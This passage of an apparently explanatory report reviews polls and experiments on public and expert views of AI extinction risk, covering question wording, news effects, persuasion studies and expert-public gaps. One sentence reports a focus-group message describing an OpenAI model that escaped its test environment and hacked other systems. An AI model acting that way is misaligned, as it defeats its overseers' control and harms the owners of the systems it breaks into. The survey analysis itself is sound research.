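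The effect distorts comparisons over time less. In 2022 the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years away. Both 2023 figures are closer than that, so the conclusion that researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner doesn't depend on the form of the question.

### Percentages or odds

In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The three versions of AI Impacts' direct question about extinction or disempowerment, all answered in percentages, had medians between 5% and 10%.

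Both forms can mislead. On a percentage scale, 0 and 1 are the only whole numbers that suit an event that almost certainly won't happen. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out may well type 1 or 5, which are familiar and sound small, and few people would think to type 0.0001.

Asking for odds makes tiny probabilities easier to give, but after reading examples such as lightning strikes, people may assume that extinction is a similarly freak event and choose a number close to the ones they have just seen. Psychologists call this anchoring. Most people also have little feel for such small probabilities. One in 100,000 and 1 in 15 million both sound like "practically never", though the first is 150 times more likely.

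Nobody can check either answer against events, but there is some reason to think that 1 in 15 million is too low. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out from natural causes in any 77-year period. That is more than a thousand times higher than 1 in 15 million, before counting nuclear weapons or AI. We can't check the 5% this way, because most of it presumably reflects dangers that people have created recently.

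One of the institute's researchers has argued that this is a problem with measuring very small probabilities, not a framing effect in the usual sense. If so, the answer format should matter most for people who consider the risk tiny, and much less for people who would put it at 20% or 30%. Some of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts who gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance may have meant only "unlikely, but not impossible". This explanation is less convincing for the 38% who gave at least 10%.

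### Four American polls from 2026

In 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction ranged from 27% in The Argument's poll, which Jain reported, to 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll. YouGov's survey about technology and a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico fell in between. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) details the Politico poll.

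| Poll | When | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March | 2,177 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
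| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The Argument's 27% and Politico's 63% may not conflict. In the Politico poll, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could reasonably call that a moderate risk but would not call extinction likely. That person would count towards the 63% but not the 27%.

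The choice between "concerned" and "likely" may matter less than it seems. In a 2023 YouGov poll that asked about both, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Someone who thinks extinction is merely possible can easily answer "somewhat likely", and The Argument's figure could be lower because its respondents chose from a different set of answers.

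Changing "a technology" to "AI" also made little difference. About a month after its technology survey, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. In total, 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat), compared with 41% for technology in general. The figure for AI should be the lower one, because anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about a technology. The difference is small enough to be chance, but question order may have contributed, since respondents had already rated their concern about deepfakes, surveillance and other harms from AI.

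Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with, because people could be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival even if they expected humanity to survive. YouGov's question uses "will" instead of "could", but it softens this by referring to "the possibility that" AI will end the human race. The difference between threatening survival and ending it is probably more important.

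The polls also differ in how many people gave no opinion. In YouGov's spring survey about AI, 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who took a side, 54% were concerned in the YouGov survey and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll. Counting only these people reduces the gap from 28 points to 20, so roughly eight points of it arise because people could answer "not sure" in the YouGov survey, while most took a side in the Quinnipiac poll.

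Differences in who was eligible probably matter less, because most US adults are citizens and most citizens are registered to vote. How pollsters find people within those three populations could still change the results by several points, as it did for attitudes to sentient AI.

### News before the September polls

The two highest figures come from September, after unusually alarming news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Public First began its interviews within days. Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents in its release.

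The best way to judge the effect of news is with a question whose wording stayed the same. YouGov (2023) found 46% of 20,810 adults concerned about AI ending the human race on 3 April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, and 43% in November. The figure was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. By spring 2026 it was back to 45%. Events, or chance differences between samples, can therefore move this number by about ten points without any change of wording.

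In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. About a third of US adults are conservatives, so if everyone else had been as worried as liberals, the national figure would have been about 55%. On that rough estimate, news accounts for about 10 of the 28 points between YouGov's spring result and Quinnipiac's, and the other 18 come from wording, answer options and polling methods. This assumes that YouGov's interviews came after the warnings and that moderates were no more worried than liberals.

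In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings don't seem to have made people more negative about AI in general, though they could still have made people more afraid of extinction.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because the four polls differ in wording, date, answer options and sample, and no calculation can fully separate the effects of each. A pollster could have settled much of the question in September by giving a random half of one sample YouGov's wording and the other half Quinnipiac's.

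### Asking a 2023 poll again

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities repeated several questions from recent polls, with changes meant to make them clearer or more neutral. It surveyed 2,444 US adults through Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole population would have answered.

| Subject | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research | YouGov: 58% to 61% support, 19% to 23% oppose | 51% support, 25% oppose |
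| Extinction from AI | YouGov: 44% at least somewhat likely, with no time limit | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 years |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | Monmouth University: 55% in favour, 41% against | 70% in favour, 21% against |
| Overall effect of AI | Monmouth University: 9% more good than harm, 41% more harm | 48% more good than harm, 31% more harm |

The question about extinction changed the most. Without a time limit, someone can answer "likely" while thinking of the year 3000. The answer options changed too. People who would have chosen "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll may have chosen "slightly likely" here, which didn't count towards the 9% or the 22%. The same people answered for both periods, so the rise from 9% to 22% shows that they took the time limit seriously, or at least realised that the longer period should get the higher answer.

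Support for the pause was seven to ten points lower in Rethink Priorities' survey than in YouGov's, which Rethink Priorities thinks may be due to its more neutral wording. One of YouGov's versions said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" had signed it and added that other leaders disagreed. It wanted to reduce demand effects, which occur when respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants.

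That is plausible, but two of the other results are reasons for caution. One of YouGov's own versions included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause. On regulation, Rethink Priorities used almost the same wording as Monmouth University and got a figure 15 points higher. If differences in samples and dates can produce a gap that large, they could easily produce one of seven to ten points.

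People can express high concern about AI in a poll but worry about it very little day to day, because a rating of concern can reflect how likely or severe they think a harm is as well as how anxious they feel. When Rethink Priorities asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. The question covered all of AI's harms, so presumably even fewer worried a lot about extinction.

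People may also hide what they think. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People who are embarrassed to admit a belief may still attribute it to others, so the true figure could be higher than 9%. But respondents may have overestimated how worried other people were, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

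### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, particularly if they have never thought about the subject. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It raises the share of people who agree in agree-or-disagree questions, including those about banning sentient AI and whether AI will cross boundaries it shouldn't. It could also help explain why many Americans seem to accept both that machines will probably outthink people and that machines never will.

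Question wording may partly explain why surveys differ on legal rights for conscious machines. In YouGov's spring survey, 14% of respondents said conscious AI systems should have some legal rights or protections, 55% said they should not have any and 30% were not sure. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 48% of the public agreed that an AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment. YouGov asked a yes-or-no question, while Dreksler and colleagues asked whether people agreed with a sympathetic statement, which may have raised support because some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. That tendency is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a different sample two years earlier and asked respondents to imagine being confident that the AI had experiences.

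A similar readiness to say yes can affect ratings. In its 2023 poll, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion. A quarter thought aliens were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, so some of the 44% who said the same about AI were probably answering just as casually. The 19-point gap between AI and aliens is better evidence of a specific fear of AI than the 44% alone.

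Pollsters can reduce the problem by giving both sides of an argument. In the Politico poll, 48% chose the view that AI is "good enough" and companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% chose to continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. By contrast, when Quinnipiac asked about guardrails for AI, 91% called them very or somewhat important. It is hard to call guardrails unimportant, and respondents didn't have to decide what the guardrails would stop.

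### Who pays for the poll

Advocacy groups sponsor many polls about AI, and they can influence the results without falsifying anything. They choose the subject, write and order the questions, and can publicise the answers that help them. The Sentience Institute's two 2023 figures for support for a ban on sentient AI, 62% and 69%, are both honest, but a campaigner who wanted a ban would prefer to cite the higher one.

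OpenAI paid for the data centre poll, but NBC News found a matching figure, which shows that a sponsor's interest doesn't make a result wrong. Rethink Priorities published its 2023 results on a forum popular with people who want to reduce extinction risk, but its estimates for extinction and for a pause were lower than YouGov's. The exact question is usually a better guide to bias than the sponsor's name, and a result is more believable if a pollster with different interests reproduces it.

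The order of questions is harder to check, even in polls by commercial firms with no obvious stake in the answer. YouGov says it left 55 questions out of its published results for the spring survey. Those questions may have had nothing to do with AI, but readers can't tell what else respondents were asked before the question on extinction.

### Errors in summarising the answers

News headlines can also reword a poll's results. Politico's respondents rated a risk rather than describing their feelings, but the headline on Landymore's article says that most Americans are "terrified" of AI, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes the same result as fear. When YouGov let people choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared". YouGov asked this five months before the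 September warnings, but a rise from 23% to a majority would be extraordinary.

Specialists make such mistakes too. A question covered in LEAP's first report described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute originally presented that figure as the chance of the scenario happening.

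A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate's chance of winning is close to 100%. Likewise, an expert would answer "23%" whether they were 99% sure or only 51% sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The answer doesn't show how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is.

One of the report's authors initially defended presenting the figures as probabilities. The panel's eventual opinion stands in for a fact that nobody can measure directly, and asking forecasters to predict that opinion lets the institute reward the accurate ones. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. The blogger titotal and another critic kept objecting, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report.

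The critics also objected that the survey had no option for people who expected less progress than the slow scenario described. In that scenario, AI could complete about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The author replied that "best match" covered any slower outcome, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, panellists who agreed about future progress could still have chosen different scenarios because they disagreed about what AI could already do.

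### AI, AGI and superintelligence

How a question describes AI can change what respondents imagine. Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" in the poll where only 9% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspects that this phrase made people picture something hostile, which may partly explain why the figure in its own poll was 48%. Its poll also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned only slightly one way could say so instead of choosing the middle option.

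A proper test of the wording's effect would ask three random groups the same question, using "AI" for one, "AGI" for another and "superintelligence" for the third. It would also need versions with and without definitions, since some people won't know the terms. Without such a test, it is unclear whether people who oppose "superintelligence" object to machines far beyond human ability or are reacting to an ominous word. The Sentience Institute avoided the word by asking about a ban on AI "smarter than humans".

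The meaning of "superintelligence" may be changing in the United States. On 29 September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If the usage spreads, some respondents will think of a chatbot or a tax agency's software when a pollster says "superintelligence". That could reduce opposition to superintelligence by making the word sound more ordinary, or it could make people more suspicious of ordinary AI by giving it a more alarming name.

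Polls from before and after the order may therefore measure different things even if they use identical wording. The poll that found over half of voters opposed to companies building superintelligence came out about a month later, just before the midterm elections. Probably few people had learned the official usage by then, but pollsters who want to track this opinion will need to define the word in the question.

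## Experiments that show people arguments or news about AI risk

Other experiments keep the wording of the question the same but first give people an argument or some news about AI risk, to see whether it changes their answers. Researchers have used this method to study whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes, and whether such warnings persuade anyone.

### The distraction claim

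The most prominent version of the distraction claim is *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial published by the journal Nature in June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought such talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes them comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues.

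Others have made similar complaints. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists blame reporters as well as technology leaders. Ball (2026), writing after the extinction warnings of September 2026, adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but thinks the warnings also work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends them to, because customers may infer that AI capable of wiping out civilisation can also answer their emails.

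Price replies that governments can regulate for both kinds of risk, and that ignoring either would handicap them. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's present problems could also help prevent extinction.

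The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and predicts that the two worries will rise together, because a new reason to fear something doesn't usually make the old reasons less frightening. The post also quotes Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, admitting that he had been wrong about distraction. He now thinks the evidence doesn't support a distraction effect on either individual opinions or the groups that lobby governments. He says that campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

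Narayanan's distinction matters because the experiments can test only the effect on individual opinions. *Nature*'s editors worried mostly about arms races, investment and who gets to speak, and a survey of newspaper readers can't show whether those worries were justified.

### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that several other surveys of AI attitudes have used, and nobody took part twice.

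Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

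Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. This table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating compared with the control group:

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
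| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

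An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the distance from bottom to top.

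The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had just read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, perhaps because a biased hiring system seems minor compared with extinction. After correction, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (0.051 against a cut-off of 0.05). But the June experiment found a small rise instead, and its figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Half the people in the May experiment were British and everyone in June was American, so the effect may be specific to Britain, but chance seems a simpler explanation.

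There is only modest evidence that the two worries rise together. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, but only the one from February remained statistically significant after the correction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that news about extinction clearly increases concern about immediate harms, which overstates the evidence.

Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential risks and thought AI more capable of causing them, even if they had just read about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms. The blog post objects that considering something less likely isn't the same as being less concerned about it, which seems right. The question on likelihood also covered only the next ten years, which tends to lower the ratings for long-term risks. Participants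 rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. It is hard to believe they think extinction would be about as bad as something like biased software, so they may not have used the scale to compare one outcome with another.

### What the headline experiments leave open

The experiments measured how a few minutes' reading affected answers given straight afterwards, so they can't show the effect of years of news coverage. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably already heard warnings about extinction. If those warnings had distracted people in 2023, the effect would be present in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

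The survey's questions about immediate harms also reminded everybody of them. Distraction mainly affects which problems come to mind, and someone who has forgotten about biased software can still rate it as serious when a survey mentions it. An open question after the headlines would have been a better test. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings and asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article reports effects only on the ratings.

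The experiments also didn't measure media space, research funding or lawmakers' attention, which are all more limited than a person's capacity to worry. A front-page story about extinction, for example, takes space that could have gone to deepfakes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords warned of this kind of distraction, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not keep policymakers from more immediate issues. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes describes her result more cautiously than her paper's title does, saying only that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

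### A talk at Harvard

Headlines are a weak form of persuasion. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear the full argument about AI risk from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

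In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions before and after the event, and could match the answers of 89 people. The main question used AI Impacts' wording on extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

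The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because moving up even one range counts as 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Had heard or read about the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
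|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The simplest explanation is that people who already knew the argument had taken it into account before they arrived. The fall among experts comes from only two people changing their answers, so it means very little. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people shaken by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much about the subject, which would exaggerate the pattern.

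The audience also became more confident in its estimates. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% before the hour-long talk to 28% after it. The increase was largest among people who had heard only a little about the subject, who also became more worried.

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. People who attend a weekday evening talk arguing that AI will kill everyone may also be unusually open to the argument. Half the audience isn't in the matched results, including 40 people who answered beforehand but not afterwards. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the true average change was smaller.

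There was no control group either. An hour left little time for news to change people's answers, but people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously. Soares was also testing his own talk, so he had an interest in the outcome. A fairer test would randomly assign half the audience to a lecture on something else.

### Experiments with arguments and articles

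*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article on catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risks, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most. The share of people who gave the risk the highest possible rating was 2% in the control group and 9% among those who read the article, and the share who gave it the lowest was a third of the control group's. The article also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though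 the difference could be due to chance. Johanna thinks it helped that readers came away believing regulation would work. The dissertation tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, so its smaller differences are weak evidence, but the main effect of the frightening article appeared on every measure of existential risk.

AI Impacts tested individual arguments for AI risk on about 570 people and found much smaller effects. In one version of its survey, which paired an argument with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate of extinction risk than raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. People's first estimates and how much they changed them both depended on whether they answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, so the answer format may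 explain part of such a small change.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools or change happening too quickly. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, came next. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective, though campaigners often use it, including in the one-sentence statement on AI risk of 2023.

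At Harvard, estimates went up even though Kestin raised objections, which seems to conflict with the effect of the counterarguments on AI Impacts' respondents. The effect may depend largely on which side's argument comes last, since Soares could answer each objection on the spot, while AI Impacts' respondents read objections that nobody answered. Months of two-sided argument also failed to persuade superforecasters of the experts' view of extinction.

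The effects appear much larger when researchers ask people whether an article changed their minds. In a pilot study that Wilson describes, 52% said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Their concern may have risen much less than their answers suggest, because people are poor judges of their own earlier opinions, and anyone who has just read an article for a researcher can guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

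### Whether the effect lasts

None of these studies reports a follow-up weeks later, so the best evidence on how long such effects last comes from experiments on other topics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a steeper decline. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 14% of its original size, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders.

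If the 12-point rise among newcomers at Harvard faded at similar rates, two to five points would remain. An hour-long lecture may well be more memorable than a few minutes with a chatbot, but it is just as possible that the newcomers answered partly out of politeness and that the effect disappeared soon after they left.

Survey experiments may also overstate how much messages affect people in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers first repeated the usual experiment with 1,406 people. A single open conversation with a chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), a large effect for a survey. But eight weeks of covert persuasion outside the survey had little effect. Hidden persuasion may work differently from an open argument, but the result gives reason to doubt that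 repeating a message always adds to its effect.

Changes in public opinion fit fairly well with the idea that the effect of alarming news wears off. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race was high just after the 2023 open letter, lower by late 2024 and back up by spring 2026.

### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners usually want people to act, which is different from making them worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people most inclined to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to their elected representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

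They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least, and a score of zero means they picked it as each about equally often.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, the mental health messages would have averaged about zero.

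In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although their summary says it performed worst in every group. The middling result for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people don't reject every message about mass death, and they may respond better when they can picture the cause.

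This scoring can't show whether any of the messages works, because every question produces one winner and one loser. The six themes would still be ranked from first to last if all of them moved people to act, or if none did. There was no control group, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone acted. Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt that the messages work, since people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

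The test came from organisations that want the public to demand stronger AI policy. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously and say early warnings about it moved them to act. They had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail with everyone else. But they did want to recommend a strategy, and the paper presents the test as validating an argument it has already made.

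According to that argument, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that these tendencies explain reactions to AI risk. They also cite Google search interest in "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the first international AI safety summit, then jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

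Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have since partly tested the part about personal connection on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, they had people write a story with an AI about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In the science funding experiment, the failure was a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training. In the satellite experiment, it was a cyberattack. Writing the story made the two risks feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. When the comparison group had instead written about something unrelated, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

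Making extinction feel personal might therefore raise support for AI policy a lot or hardly at all. The contrast between the two subjects is some reason to expect a larger effect where people have less settled opinions. In the science funding experiment, nearly all the change in support came from people who knew little about the subject, and the result at Harvard was similar.

These results are compatible with the headline experiments. Reading about extinction can make it seem more plausible, but still less plausible than worries that already ranked above it. Johanna's frightening article more than quadrupled the share who gave existential risk the highest rating, but nine in ten readers still chose something lower. The article also made people slightly more inclined to read and talk about the subject, but intending to read more about AI takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.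 In larger-scale polling, too, most of the voters who told Jain's magazine that extinction was likely did not count AI among their top two issues.

Some campaigners have responded by putting the familiar harms first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups in July and August 2026 reacted to messages about AI risk. The message that was effective with both liberals and conservatives, men and women, began with jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes. Without a randomised comparison, it isn't clear whether the order mattered or whether the early parts accounted for the whole effect.

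Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by familiar harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A scandal over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help with both. They admit that it could just as easily lead to age limits and warning labels. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* fears that people who see bias or job losses as the real problem will draw money and talent away from preventing extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, which could help test whether such news lowers concern about extinction, but they report in detail only the effects of the extinction headlines.

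## Differences between experts, the public and groups within each

People who work on AI expect far more good from it than the general public does, but they worry about some near-term harms as much as the public does, or more. The two groups disagree most about jobs and long-term concerns, and experts also disagree a good deal among themselves.

### American experts and the American public

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed both groups between August and October 2024. The experts had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

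| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
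| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

Although the experts were optimistic, they were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information and equally worried about bias. Most people in both groups also feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

The public and experts rank these concerns differently, though. Among the public, bias came last of the four concerns in the table, but only two points behind human connection. Among experts, bias came second and job loss came last by a wide margin. One likely reason is that AI experts had little cause to fear for their own work in 2024. However, experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%).

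Researchers in other countries seem to hold similar views. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers in the London survey thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite. Still, 77% of the researchers chose misinformation from a list of possible negative effects.

In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel asked its members about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect.

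LEAP's figure for experts is almost the same as Pew's, but its figure for the public is 25 points higher. A change in opinion probably doesn't explain the difference, since other polls give little sign that Americans became fonder of AI between 2024 and 2026. More likely, the two organisations recruited different kinds of people, or LEAP's respondents found it harder to avoid taking a side. It is well established that experts are more optimistic than the public, but not by how much, since they were more than three times as likely to be optimistic in Pew's comparison and only about 1.4 times as likely in LEAP's.

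LEAP's public was less optimistic than its experts and also expected less powerful AI. The median member of the public expected AI to reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2037, while the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040. On a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8, its average forecast was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts. People who expect AI to do less may also expect fewer benefits from it.

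### A German comparison with long-term items

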